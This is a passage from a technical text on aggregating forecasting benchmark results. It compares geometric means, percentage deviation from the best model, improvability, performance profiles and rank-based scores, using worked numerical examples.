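$$\frac{G_i}{G_k} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{E_{ij}/E_{bj}}{E_{kj}/E_{bj}}\right)^{1/m} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{E_{ij}}{E_{kj}}\right)^{1/m}.$$

Changing the baseline multiplies every model's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking or the percentage gap between two models. This holds as long as all models have scores on the same datasets and test days, and no error is zero.

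The proof also holds when $E_{bj}$ is something other than a baseline's error, such as the average value of the series, the denominator of MASE or a conversion factor from megawatts to gigawatts, because it cancels in the same way. With a geometric mean over datasets, the choice among these scales does not change the ranking. Each dataset has equal weight in the sense that reducing the error by 10 percent on any dataset improves the score by the same factor.

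The choice of mean matters for two models in the *EnergyBench* results. One is a linear regression that uses weather forecasts and two years of data. The other is a version of Timestral, a large pretrained model, that uses only the past values of each series. The table gives their relative errors against last week's value and, by division, against yesterday's value. The conversion is approximate because the forecasts did not all cover the same days.

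| Baseline and model | Price | Wind | Solar | Demand | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week: regression | 0.273 | 0.184 | 0.474 | 1.514 | 0.611 | 0.436 |
| Last week: Timestral | 0.318 | 0.541 | 0.686 | 0.613 | 0.540 | 0.519 |
| Yesterday: regression | 0.574 | 0.291 | 0.496 | 0.794 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Yesterday: Timestral | 0.668 | 0.856 | 0.718 | 0.321 | 0.641 | 0.603 |

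Timestral has the lower arithmetic mean of scaled errors when the baseline is last week's value, but the regression has the lower mean when the baseline is yesterday's value, even though the models' forecasts are the same. The regression is better on everything except demand, where it is much worse, so the comparison depends on how much weight demand gets. Yesterday's demand is a poor forecast when today is a Saturday, and the yesterday baseline's error on demand is nearly twice that of the last-week baseline. Dividing by this larger error shrinks the regression's one bad result. The geometric mean favours the regression by 16 percent with either baseline.

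### Weighted averages in practice

Davydenko and Fildes proposed a weighted version of the geometric mean, the average relative MAE, in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (2013):

$$\mathrm{AvgRelMAE} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_j n_j \ln r_j}{\sum_j n_j}\right),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of forecasts for series $j$. With equal $n_j$ this is the ordinary geometric mean. The weights reduce the influence of short series, whose relative errors are less reliable.

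They tested it on 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods. Software produced a monthly sales forecast for each product, and the company's experts adjusted about 69 percent of the 6,882 forecasts. The question was whether the adjustments helped. Earlier studies had given conflicting answers, and so did the different measures on this one set of data. For upward adjustments, the results were:

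| Measure | Software forecast | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE (%) | 38.85 | 61.54 |
| MAE divided by average sales | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| MASE | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.96 |

By these figures the experts made the forecasts much worse, somewhat worse, no different or slightly better. The last three measures all start from the MAE of each product and agree on which forecast was better for that product. They disagree overall only because they give the products different weights. A few products with low sales and large errors can dominate an arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean is closer to the typical proportional change. (Downward adjustments helped on every one of these measures, by 29 percent on the average relative MAE.)

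The geometric mean has become common in forecasting benchmarks. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better background texts help a language model forecast nine series from an older benchmark. Replacing the texts lowered the geometric mean of the MASEs from 0.906 to 0.840, a 7.3 percent reduction. Any other fixed scale for each series would have given the same percentage, because the denominators cancel in the ratio of the two means.

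*fev-bench* reports the result as a skill score, which is one minus the geometric mean of the relative errors:

$$S_i = 1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{E_{ij}}{E_{bj}};\,0.01,\,100\right)\right).$$

The clip function limits each ratio to the range from 0.01 to 100. If a model has relative errors of 0.5, 2 and 0.8 on three tasks, their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8, or about 0.93. The skill score is 1 minus this mean, or about 0.07, so the model's average error, measured this way, is about 7 percent lower than the baseline's. A score of 0 means the model equals the baseline, and a negative score means it is worse.

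The errors $E_{ij}$ in *fev-bench* are MASEs, and many tasks contain more than one series. Shchur and colleagues take the arithmetic mean over the series in each task, so the MASE denominators still determine how much each series counts within its task. The cancellation applies only to the second stage, across tasks.

### What the geometric mean costs

A ratio close to zero can dominate the product. Suppose a model equals the baseline on eleven datasets but is almost perfect on a twelfth, with a relative error of 0.0001. Its geometric mean is $0.0001^{1/12} \approx 0.46$, the same as if it had cut the error by more than half on every dataset. An error of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, the best possible score, however bad the other eleven results were. This can happen on a series that stays constant throughout the test period, which is easy to forecast.

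Clipping reduces this effect. In the same example, it raises the ratio to 0.01 and the geometric mean to 0.68, which is still a large reward for one dataset. It also weakens the proof, because the baseline's error no longer cancels out when a ratio is clipped. Two models with ratios of 0.005 and 0.002 both get 0.01 and appear equal. If the baseline's error were five times smaller, their ratios would be 0.025 and 0.01, and the difference would reappear. Shchur and colleagues therefore state that their ranking is independent of the baseline only as long as all ratios stay within the limits.

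A more fundamental objection is that the geometric mean does not estimate anything that a user pays. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, made this point in reply to Fleming and Wallace, using one of their own examples. Three processors run two programs, which make up 60 and 40 percent of the workload:

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
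| Time for program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time for program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y takes the longest to complete the workload but has the best geometric mean. Smith accepted that the geometric mean gives the same ranking with any reference machine, but called it "consistently wrong". Smith advised adding up the times before dividing by the reference machine's total.

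This objection is decisive when the errors have a meaningful total. A company that buys the same amount of power in twelve markets, and loses money in proportion to its errors in euros, should compare total errors. A model that halves a small error in one market and doubles a large one in another will cost it money, even though the geometric mean is unchanged. But Smith's programs were all timed in the same unit and had known shares of the workload. A benchmark that combines energy, retail and health data usually has neither a common unit nor known shares, so its errors have no meaningful total. An arithmetic mean of relative errors doesn't provide one, because its weights come from the baseline and not from any user's costs. For such a benchmark the geometric mean is the better default, provided that readers take it as an average proportional improvement and not as a saving.

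### Adding up the days before dividing

Smith's advice to add first and divide afterwards applies within a single dataset, where all the errors share a unit, and *EnergyBench* follows it. Every day at 11:30, half an hour before the day-ahead auction closes, the benchmark saves a copy of the available data and runs every model on it. The models forecast all 96 quarter-hours of the next day for 24 series, covering the four quantities in each of the six zones. Forecasts cannot change after the auction closes, so models cannot benefit from information that a trader would not have had.

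For each series, Genov and colleagues add up the model's absolute errors over all days and quarter-hours, do the same for the baseline, and only then divide:

$$\mathrm{RelMAE} = \frac{\sum_d\sum_t |e_{d,t}|}{\sum_d\sum_t |e^{\,b}_{d,t}|}.$$

The relative RMSE is calculated by adding up the squared errors, dividing, and then taking the square root. A geometric mean then combines the results across series.

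The alternative is to compute a ratio for each day and average the ratios. Suppose that on 15 ordinary days the baseline has an error of 20 and the model an error of 8, so the daily ratio is 0.4. On one calm day, last week's price is almost exactly right, so the baseline's error is 1, the model's is 4 and the ratio is 4. Although the model's error is smallest on the calm day, including that day raises the average daily ratio from 0.4 to 0.625. The ratio of the summed errors is 124/301, or about 0.41.

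The results differ because, by the same identity as for plain averages, a ratio of sums is a weighted average of the daily ratios, with weights proportional to the baseline's error on each day. The calm day therefore gets a weight of 1/301 instead of 1/16. Weighting by error size was a problem across datasets, where it let errors in megawatts outweigh errors in euros, but within one series it only makes every euro of error count equally.

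The order matters especially on a short record. In the first 32 days of the benchmark, the series in the standings had between 16 and 32 scored days each, so a single extreme ratio could have moved a model several places. On a longer record, each calm day counts for less but there are more of them, so the average ratio would still be too high. A drawback of adding first is that a few volatile days may supply most of the total.

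Taking ratios of individual errors before averaging can also mislead when neither forecast is lucky. Davydenko and Fildes consider two methods whose errors have the same variance, and therefore the same expected squared error. One method's errors follow a normal distribution, while the other's are mostly small with occasional very large ones. The geometric mean of the ratios of individual errors is about 0.69, a large apparent advantage for the second method. They find that computing an average error for each series before taking the ratio makes this kind of bias negligible in most cases once a series has more than five forecasts.

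After adding up the days, *EnergyBench* gives every series the same weight, so eastern Denmark counts as much as Germany. Genov and colleagues chose this to measure performance across forecasting problems rather than where most energy is at stake. But equal weighting is risky when a series is short, because it counts as much as a long one. Danish demand had only twelve scored days because of gaps in the published data, so they left it out of the standings. The average relative MAE would have kept the series but given it less weight.

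Even a relative error depends on which days it covers, since some days are harder for a model than for the baseline. Timestral without weather data had a relative error of 0.511 over its 18 days in the benchmark but 0.443 over the last nine. A model that joined for only those nine days would have had an easier test, so a fair comparison must use only the days that both models forecast. Genov and colleagues compared two versions of the pretrained model Chronos-2 on the days and series that both forecast, and found that adding weather data and other outside inputs lowered its relative error from 0.569 to 0.295.

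## Percentage deviation from the best model

A relative error against a fixed baseline shows how much a model improves on a simple forecast, but not whether another model did better. With 58 models and 12 datasets, Ziel and Weron found it hard to rank their models from the individual results, so they measured how far, in percent, each model was from the best one on each market. They called the average across markets the mean percentage deviation from the best (m.p.d.f.b.).

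To compute it, let $E_{ij}$ be the error of model $i$ on dataset $j$, and find the lowest error that any compared model reached on that dataset, $M_j = \min_k E_{kj}$. Then take the percentage by which each model's error exceeds $M_j$, and average these percentages over the $m$ datasets:

$$\mathrm{m.p.d.f.b.}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{E_{ij}-M_j}{M_j}\times 100\%.$$

The two models from the earlier example of average superiority had MAEs of 4.0, 5.0 and 6.6 (model A) and 4.6, 5.6 and 6.0 (model B). The lowest errors are 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0, which gives these deviations:

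| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | m.p.d.f.b. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Model B | 15% | 12% | 0% | 9.0% |

The error can be the MAE, the RMSE or any other point-forecast measure, but scores based on different measures are not comparable. For example, a model whose RMSE is 5 percent above the lowest has a mean squared error 10.25 percent above the lowest, so omitting the square root roughly doubles the deviation.

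The score has no units, so markets in euros and dollars can go into the same average. It also needs no baseline, which avoids the problem of a baseline that happens to be very good or very bad on some dataset. Ziel and Weron describe an "optimal model" made up of the best performer on each dataset, and the m.p.d.f.b. is the average percentage increase in error from using one model everywhere instead. A company that uses model A for all three datasets has errors 3.3 percent higher, on average, than if it had used B for dataset 3.

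This measure is an average of percentages, not the percentage increase in total error. Model A's three errors add up to 15.6 and the lowest errors to 15.0, so its total is 4 percent higher. The best model on each dataset is also known only after the test period. If all the models in a comparison are poor, the least poor can still score close to zero, which is a reason to include a simple baseline even though the formula doesn't need one.

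### The older measure in absolute units

Ziel and Weron adapted their score from the m.d.f.b., an earlier score that is not expressed as a percentage. They trace the m.d.f.b. to two papers. *Forecasting spot electricity prices* (Weron and Misiorek, 2008) compared 12 methods on Californian and Nordic prices. *An empirical comparison of alternative schemes for combining electricity spot price forecasts* (Nowotarski, Raviv and colleagues, 2014) tested seven ways of averaging forecasts, and one way of selecting among them, in three markets.

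The older measure averages the plain gaps between a model's error and the lowest error:

$$\mathrm{m.d.f.b.}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(E_{ij}-M_j) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}E_{ij}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}M_j.$$

The last term is the same for every model, so the m.d.f.b. ranks models exactly as their average errors do. *Forecast averaging as a method to mitigate risks related to decision making* (Nowotarski, 2017) presents results for nine forecasts of the Nordic market in 2010 that fit this formula. The simple average of all the individual forecasts had a mean weekly error of 8.25 and an m.d.f.b. of 1.07. The most accurate scheme had 7.80 and 0.62, and the least accurate had 9.58 and 2.40. The mean weekly error exceeds the m.d.f.b. by 7.18 or 7.19 for all nine forecasts, and the variation comes from rounding.

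The m.d.f.b. therefore helps interpret the average error but adds no new information about the ranking. It works well for weekly errors from one market, but with 12 markets of different scale it has the same defects as any plain average. Dividing by $M_j$ removes these defects but makes the ranking depend on which other models are in the study.

### How a third model can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A has errors of 10 and 10 on two datasets, and model B has errors of 9 and 11.5. The lowest errors are 9 and 10. A is 11.1 percent above the best on the first dataset and equal to it on the second, so its average deviation is 5.6 percent. B is equal to the best on the first and 15 percent above it on the second, so its average deviation is 7.5 percent and it ranks behind A.

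Adding model C, with errors of 3 and 100, lowers the best error on the first dataset from 9 to 3, although few users would want C for both datasets. On the first dataset, A's error is now 233.3 percent above the best and B's is 200 percent above. Their scores become 116.7 and 107.5 percent, so B now ranks ahead of A even though neither model's forecasts have changed.

The reason is visible in the difference between the two scores. If $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the errors of the two models, the difference is

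$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{A_j-B_j}{M_j}\times 100\%.$$

Each dataset has a weight of $1/M_j$, so when C cuts the lowest error on the first dataset to a third of its previous value, that dataset's weight triples. B's one-unit advantage there rises from 11.1 to 33.3 points, while A's advantage on the second dataset stays at 15.

A new model can affect the ranking of the others only if it sets a new lowest error on at least one dataset. It can reverse the order of A and B only if each of them is better than the other on some dataset. If A has the lower error on every dataset, all the terms in the sum have the same sign, so A stays ahead whatever the weights.

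Reversals also require a large change in the lowest errors unless the two models' scores are almost equal. Two of Ziel and Weron's strongest models score 0.58 and 0.62 percent, which is about as close as scores get. The second has the lower MAE on seven of the 12 datasets. Going by the published MAEs, a new model would put the second ahead only if it cut the lowest error by nearly a fifth on all seven and left it unchanged on the other five. Reversals are a more serious problem in a comparison that mixes specialised models with general ones, since a specialised model may be several times as accurate as the rest on one dataset.

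The scores are less stable than the ranking. Adding a model can lower $M_j$ but never raise it, so the m.p.d.f.b. of the existing models either stays the same or rises. A score of 2 percent in a study with five models is therefore not equivalent to 2 percent in a study with 58, even on identical data.

A geometric mean removes the effect on the ranking:

$$\left(\prod_{j=1}^{m}\frac{E_{ij}}{M_j}\right)^{1/m}-1.$$

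The lowest errors cancel when one compares two models by their geometric means, just as a baseline's errors do. The geometric mean of A's errors is 10 and that of B's is $\sqrt{9 \times 11.5} \approx 10.17$, so A is ahead by 1.7 percent with or without C. The result can still be read as a typical percentage distance from the best, and for models within a few percent of the best it nearly equals the m.p.d.f.b. The two differ substantially when a model fails badly. C's errors are 0 and 900 percent above the best, which gives an m.p.d.f.b. of 450 percent but a geometric figure of 216 percent. A user whose costs rise in proportion to the percentage excess on each dataset may prefer the m.p.d.f.b.

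### Dividing by the model's own error

A close relative of the m.p.d.f.b. divides the gap by the model's own error instead of the lowest one. *TabArena*, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, introduced it under the name improvability, in a paper by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025):

$$\mathrm{Improvability}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{E_{ij}-M_j}{E_{ij}}\times 100\%.$$

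If a model's error is 20 and the best model's error is 10, the first model's error is 100 percent above the best. Its improvability is 50 percent, because switching to the best model would remove half of its error. The two measures are nearly equal when the gap is small. For example, a model with an error 10 percent above the best has an improvability of 9.1 percent.

The two measures differ greatly for large gaps, because improvability can't exceed 100 percent. If a model's error is ten times the lowest on one of 12 datasets, that dataset alone adds 75 points to its m.p.d.f.b. but only 7.5 points to its improvability. The limit is useful when the lowest error may be close to zero, since the m.p.d.f.b. then becomes enormous for every other model. But it also means that improvability is only slightly higher for an error 100 times the lowest (99 percent) than for one ten times the lowest (90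 percent).

Improvability also depends on which other models are present, but in the opposite direction. The weight of a dataset in the comparison between two models is now proportional to $M_j$, so an unusually good result makes the dataset count for less. Model C therefore does not reverse the order of A and B, but a model D with errors of 100 and 3 does. The table gives the scores of A and B in percent, with the lower score in each pair being the better one:

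| Models compared | m.p.d.f.b. (A, B) | Improvability (A, B) | Geometric deviation (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.6, 7.5 | 5.0, 6.5 | 5.4, 7.2 |
| A, B and C | 116.7, 107.5 | 35.0, 39.9 | 82.6, 85.7 |
| A, B and D | 122.2, 141.7 | 40.0, 37.0 | 92.5, 95.8 |

Only the geometric version ranks A ahead in every row. Even so, improvability is regularly used for tabular models. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a technical report on one such model, gives it alongside the number of datasets won and an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses against other models.

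### Luck in the lowest error

The lowest measured error among many models is usually below that model's long-run error. Each model's MAE over a test period differs from its long-run value by chance, and the model with the lowest MAE is likely to be one whose MAE was below its long-run value in that period. This effect grows with the number of models in the study.

Suppose that 58 models are equally good and that their measured errors vary independently around the same true value, following a normal distribution. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. On average, the lowest of the 58 measured errors will be about 2.3 standard errors below the true value. For ten models the figure is about 1.5, and for two about 0.6. If the standard error is 1 percent of the MAE, the 58 models will have an average m.p.d.f.b. of about 2.4 percent. Yet using any one of them on every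 dataset would not increase the true error, because none is better than the others on any dataset.

Real models' errors are far from independent, because all the models forecast the same prices on the same days and a month of price spikes raises every MAE. This shared variation does not make one model look better than another. If the measured errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the advantage of the luckiest model shrinks to $2.3\sqrt{1-\rho}$ standard errors, which is about 0.7 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 0.2 at 0.99. Many of the 58 electricity models are variants of one another, so the effect in that study is probably much smaller than the independent case suggests. However, when the leading scores are below 1 percent, even an effect of a few tenths of a percent would be a large part of them.

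A dataset with fewer test days tends to add more to every model's score, because chance tends to lower its lowest error by more. The competition dataset in Ziel and Weron's study, for example, has only about a quarter as many test days as the others. If the days were equally variable and independent, its standard error would be about twice as large, and chance would lower its lowest error by about twice as much.

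Luck in $M_j$ has little effect on the ranking, because all the models are compared with the same $M_j$. An $M_j$ that is 2 percent too low increases the weight of its dataset by about 2 percent. Luck matters more when the m.p.d.f.b. is read as the accuracy a user could gain by choosing a different model for each dataset. Part of the gap between a model and the "optimal model" would disappear in the next test period, so the m.p.d.f.b. overstates this gain.

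An analyst can correct this by splitting the test period, for example by picking the best model for each dataset on the odd-numbered months and measuring the deviations from that model on the even-numbered ones. The luck that helped the winner in the odd-numbered months mostly doesn't carry over. Some deviations will then be negative, and if the average deviation is close to zero, choosing separately for each dataset brought no benefit. Splitting leaves a shorter test period for each step.

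Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, allow ties for the best model when analysing the *TabArena* results for 27 models on 51 datasets. On each dataset they find the model with the lowest average error and compare every other model with it over repeated splits into training and test data. Any model that is not significantly worse at the 5 percent level counts as joint best. By this standard, only nine of the 27 models are ever the sole best on a dataset.

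They acknowledge that a difference can fail to reach significance because there are too few repetitions, so a nonsignificant result does not prove that two models are equal. The tests are also biased in the other direction, because the reference is always the model with the lowest measured error. That model has probably had some luck, so an equally good model has a more than 5 percent chance of appearing significantly worse. The method reduces the problem of models winning by luck but does not eliminate it.

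### What the average hides

Very different models can have the same mean percentage deviation from the best model. Suppose model P has the lowest error on 11 of 12 datasets and an error 12 percent above the lowest on the other, while model Q's error is 1 percent above the lowest on all 12. Both have a mean deviation of 1 percent. P is the better choice for someone who can check in advance whether their data resemble the dataset where P did badly. Otherwise, Q is safer.

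The score also doesn't show on which datasets a model falls short of the best. Two models may each have an error 2 percent above the lowest on six of the 12 datasets and equal to it on the others, so both score 1 percent. If the six datasets are different for each model, a user who picks the better model for each dataset always gets the lowest error, but if they are the same, having both models is no better than having one. In the first example, readers can't tell from the scores of 3.3 and 9.0 percent that the second model was better on dataset 3.

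The mean gap also doesn't show how often a scheme was the best. In Nowotarski's results, the simple average of forecasts was the best scheme in only one week, while PW, a scheme with estimated weights, was the best in five. But the simple average had the smaller mean gap, 1.07 against 1.39, because it was seldom far behind the best scheme. The scheme with the largest mean gap, 2.40, was the best in two weeks.

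Tschalzev and colleagues found the same tendency in a larger experiment. They added an imaginary model to the *TabArena* results that was either first or last on each dataset, and varied how often it was first. Even when it was first on more than half of the datasets, it did not reach the top ten on improvability. Models do well on averages of this kind mainly by avoiding failures. Avoiding failures is desirable in a model that has to work everywhere without supervision, but a specialised model can look mediocre on these averages even when it is the best available for a particular kind of data. Some models with weak overall scores, including CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, are the sole best on some datasets.

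The simplest addition to the m.p.d.f.b. is the maximum deviation, which is 12 percent for P and 1 percent for Q. It is the worst deviation a user could have had after choosing the model without knowing which dataset they would face. Because it depends on one dataset, it is more sensitive to luck than the average, and it tends to grow as a study adds datasets. A study with a dozen datasets has room to print every deviation, which is better than any summary, but with a hundred datasets a graph of the distribution is easier to read.

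### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, proposed such a graph for comparing the running times of programs that solve optimisation problems. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) credits them with making the idea mainstream, though others had already used similar graphs. Performance profiles are still among the most widely used tools in that field, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026).

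The method carries over to forecasting with errors in place of running times. For each model and dataset, compute the ratio $r_{ij} = E_{ij}/M_j$. The performance profile of model $i$ is the share of datasets on which this ratio is at most $\tau$:

$$\rho_i(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of datasets with } r_{ij}\le\tau}{m}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the profile gives the share of datasets on which the model was the best, including ties. At $\tau = 1.05$ it gives the share on which the model came within 5 percent of the best, and so on. For models P and Q it looks like this:

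| | Best ($\tau = 1$) | Within 1% ($\tau = 1.01$) | Within 12% ($\tau = 1.12$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Model Q | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The profile contains the m.p.d.f.b. as an area. The average of the ratios minus one equals the area between the profile and the line at 100 percent:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(r_{ij}-1) = \int_1^\infty \bigl(1-\rho_i(\tau)\bigr)\,d\tau.$$

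For P, this area is a strip one-twelfth high and 0.12 wide. For Q, it has the full height and is 0.01 wide. Both areas are 0.01, or 1 percent, so P and Q have the same m.p.d.f.b., but the shapes are easy to tell apart on a graph.

An extreme result can change the area of the profile much more than its height. If one model's error on a single dataset increases a hundredfold, its m.p.d.f.b. may grow almost without limit. Dolan and Moré show that changing the results on one of $m$ problems can move the height of a profile by at most $1/m$ at any point. This limit is one percentage point with 100 datasets but more than eight with 12, so profiles from a small study are less stable than the smooth profiles of a large one might suggest.

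In Dolan and Moré's own comparison, the preferred program depended on the threshold. They ran four programs on 44 difficult problems in optimal control and parameter estimation. LOQO was the fastest on about 61 percent of them. MINOS did best for a user who wanted three-quarters of the problems solved as efficiently as possible. SNOPT was fastest on fewer problems than either, but it solved more than 90 percent of them. The ratios were sometimes in the hundreds, so Dolan and Moré used a logarithmic scale to fit them on one graph. Forecast errors seldom differ so much, and a scale from 0 to 20 percent above the best will often be enough for the competitive models.

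A profile can also include failures without a substitute score, such as the baseline error that Shchur and colleagues enter when a model crashes. A dataset on which the model failed never counts as within any percentage of the best, so the curve levels off below 100 percent.

A model with a higher profile can still be less accurate on some datasets, because a profile shows how many datasets fall within a threshold but not which ones. On the full set of test problems, LOQO's profile was above those of the other three programs at every threshold, but Dolan and Moré warn that this doesn't make it the fastest on every problem. For example, a model with ratios of 1 and 1.2 on two datasets has a profile that is never below that of a model with ratios of 1.3 and 1, but the first model is less accurate on the second dataset.

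Profiles also depend on the other models in the study because, like the m.p.d.f.b., they compare each model's error with the lowest error on that dataset. With only A and B from the earlier example, A is within 12 percent of the best on both datasets and B on only one. With C included, B is within a factor of 3.1 of the best on both datasets and A on only one. A reader who wants to compare just A and B should therefore recompute the ratios from those two models' errors, which is possible only if the study publishes every model's error on every dataset.

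## Ranks, win counts and win rates

Many studies publish only rank-based scores instead of a full performance profile. These scores depend only on the order of the models on each dataset, so they need no baseline or common scale. One example is the win count, the number of datasets on which a model had the lowest error.

The count of datasets won ignores everything below first place. A model that comes second on all 12 datasets has a count of zero, the same as one that comes last on all of them. Similar models also split wins. Suppose one model wins eight of the 12 datasets and a rival wins four. If a researcher adds a nearly identical version of the first model, each version may win four, the same as the rival.

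Average rank uses the full ordering of the models on each dataset. The model with the lowest error gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, and tied models each get the average of the ranks they occupy. A model's average rank, $\bar R_i$, is the mean of its ranks over all $m$ datasets.

The average win rate compares each model with every other model on every dataset and gives the share of these comparisons that it wins, with a tie counted as half a win. For $K$ models,

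$$W_i = \frac{1}{m(K-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k\neq i}\left(\mathbb{1}(E_{ij}<E_{kj})+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}(E_{ij}=E_{kj})\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A pairwise win rate is the same calculation for just two models.

### Three scores, one ranking

A model with rank $r$ on some dataset beats $K-r$ of the other $K-1$ models there. Averaging over the datasets gives

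$$W_i = \frac{K-\bar R_i}{K-1},$$

so the model with the lower average rank always has the higher win rate. Ties fit the formula too, because each tie adds half a place to the rank and removes half a win. With 21 models, one place in the average rank is worth five percentage points of win rate.

This holds only if every model has a result on every dataset. Otherwise $K$ varies between datasets, and third place among five models is a much weaker result than third place among 20.

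Some benchmarks publish Bradley-Terry scores, also known as Elo ratings. The Bradley-Terry model gives each forecasting model a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that model $i$ beats model $k$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_k)})$. Elo ratings rescale the strengths so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Shchur and colleagues prove that when all models run on all tasks, these scores also rank models in the same order as the average win rate.

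The proof uses the fact that the maximum-likelihood fit makes each model's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. If A has a higher strength than B, A has a higher expected win rate than B against every third model, and an expected win rate above one half against B itself. A's expected total of wins is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total. (A model that wins every comparison has no finite strength, so the software has to cap its strength.) The two rankings can differ when models face different opponents, because beating a strong model counts for more in the Bradley-Terry fit but not in a raw win rate.

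A study in which average rank, win rate and Elo all favour the same model has therefore found one piece of evidence, not three.

### Small wins and large losses

Suppose a model's error is 0.1 percent lower than a rival's on nine datasets, which hardly any user would notice. On the tenth, its error is 50 percent higher, which most users would notice. The model's win rate is 90 percent and its average rank is 1.1, against 1.9 for the rival. But the geometric mean of the ten error ratios is 1.04, so by that measure the model's error is 4 percent higher than the rival's.

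Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* that many people would choose a method with a 90 percent chance of a trivial loss and a 10 percent chance of a major gain, even though the average rank strongly favours its competitor.

Ranks also magnify small differences when many models have similar errors. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 13 forecasting models on data from after the most recent model's release. On hourly air-quality series, seven of the models had a mean MASE between 0.895 and 0.923. If the models were ranked by mean MASE, an increase of about 3 percent would move the best one from first place to seventh. The lowest-ranked model had a mean MASE of 1.514, and a 24 percent reduction would not have moved it up a place.

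A count of improvements can be equally misleading for a user who mainly wants to avoid making forecasts worse. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tests add-on modules that correct an existing model's forecasts. One corrector made the forecasts worse on none of 28 pairs of dataset and model, but it made official forecasts of electricity demand worse in three of seven European zones. Two other correctors raised the mean squared error by 102 and 85 percent where the official forecast was already accurate. The paper therefore reports the worst deterioration as well as the gains. For its own method, which combines correctors, the worst deterioration over the 28 pairs was 0.15 percent and the largest gain was 11.5 percent.

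### Draws and practical equivalence

One remedy for trivial wins is to count them as draws. The analyst chooses a margin $\delta$ and calculates the relative difference between two models on each dataset,

$$d_j = \frac{E_{Aj}-E_{Bj}}{E_{Bj}}.$$

Model A wins if $d_j < -\delta$, loses if $d_j > \delta$, and draws otherwise. The range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$ is the region of practical equivalence. With a margin $\delta$ of 1 percent, the model with nine tiny wins and one large loss has no wins, nine draws and one loss. If a draw counts as half a win, its win rate falls from 90 to 45 percent.

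No formula determines the margin, so the analyst has to choose it. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) treats two classifiers as equivalent if their mean accuracies differ by less than 0.01, but adds that the choice of limits depends on the analyst's experience, so no limits are uniquely correct. A sensible margin is the smallest difference that would change a decision, fixed before anyone has seen the results.

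Cerqueira and colleagues used a margin of 10 percent to compare NHITS, their most accurate model overall, with its competitors on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series. Many comparisons became draws, especially those with classical methods such as exponential smoothing. The same margin would be useless for comparing the leading electricity models. The two with average deviations of 0.58 and 0.62 percent from the best model would draw on all 12 datasets, because they can't differ by more than about 7.4 percent on any of them. A larger deviation on a single dataset would push the average above 0.62 percent.

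Counting wins and losses with a margin still ignores how large the losses outside the margin are. With a 1 percent margin, errors 2 percent and 50 percent above the rival's both count as one loss. Cerqueira and colleagues found that exponential smoothing had a record of wins, draws and losses similar to that of NHITS, but larger errors on its worst tenth of the series, which raised its average error.

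Practical equivalence also doesn't produce a ranking. If three models have errors of 4.00, 4.03 and 4.06 and the margin is 1 percent, the first draws with the second and the second draws with the third, but the first beats the third. Win/draw/loss counts are therefore best used to compare two models at a time.

### How other models change the ranks

A third model can reverse the order of two others in an average rank, as it can in the m.p.d.f.b. It doesn't need to forecast any dataset well to change the order in an average rank. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe how this can happen when researchers submit a new model together with weaker variants of it.

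Suppose models A and B each win 10 of 20 datasets, so both have a win rate of 50 percent. Researchers then add three variants of A that are always slightly worse than A. On the datasets where B is best, A comes second. On the datasets where A is best, the three variants also beat B, which falls to fifth.

| | Ranks of A | Ranks of B | Win rate of A | Win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 50% | 50% |
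| With three variants of A | 1 or 2 | 1 or 5 | 87.5% | 50% |

If B had started with a small lead, the variants would have reversed the order. Studies often include such variants for good reasons, such as showing what each component of a model contributes, so the distortion may be unintentional.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found a reversal in published results for time series classifiers on 108 datasets. When STSF replaced ResNet in the comparison, DrCIF moved from behind InceptionTime to ahead of it, although the accuracies of both were unchanged. The researchers recommend putting pairwise comparisons first, because adding or removing other models can't change them.

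Pairwise win rates may not give a consistent order. If three models rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on one dataset, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B on two of the three datasets, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. All three models have an average rank of 2.

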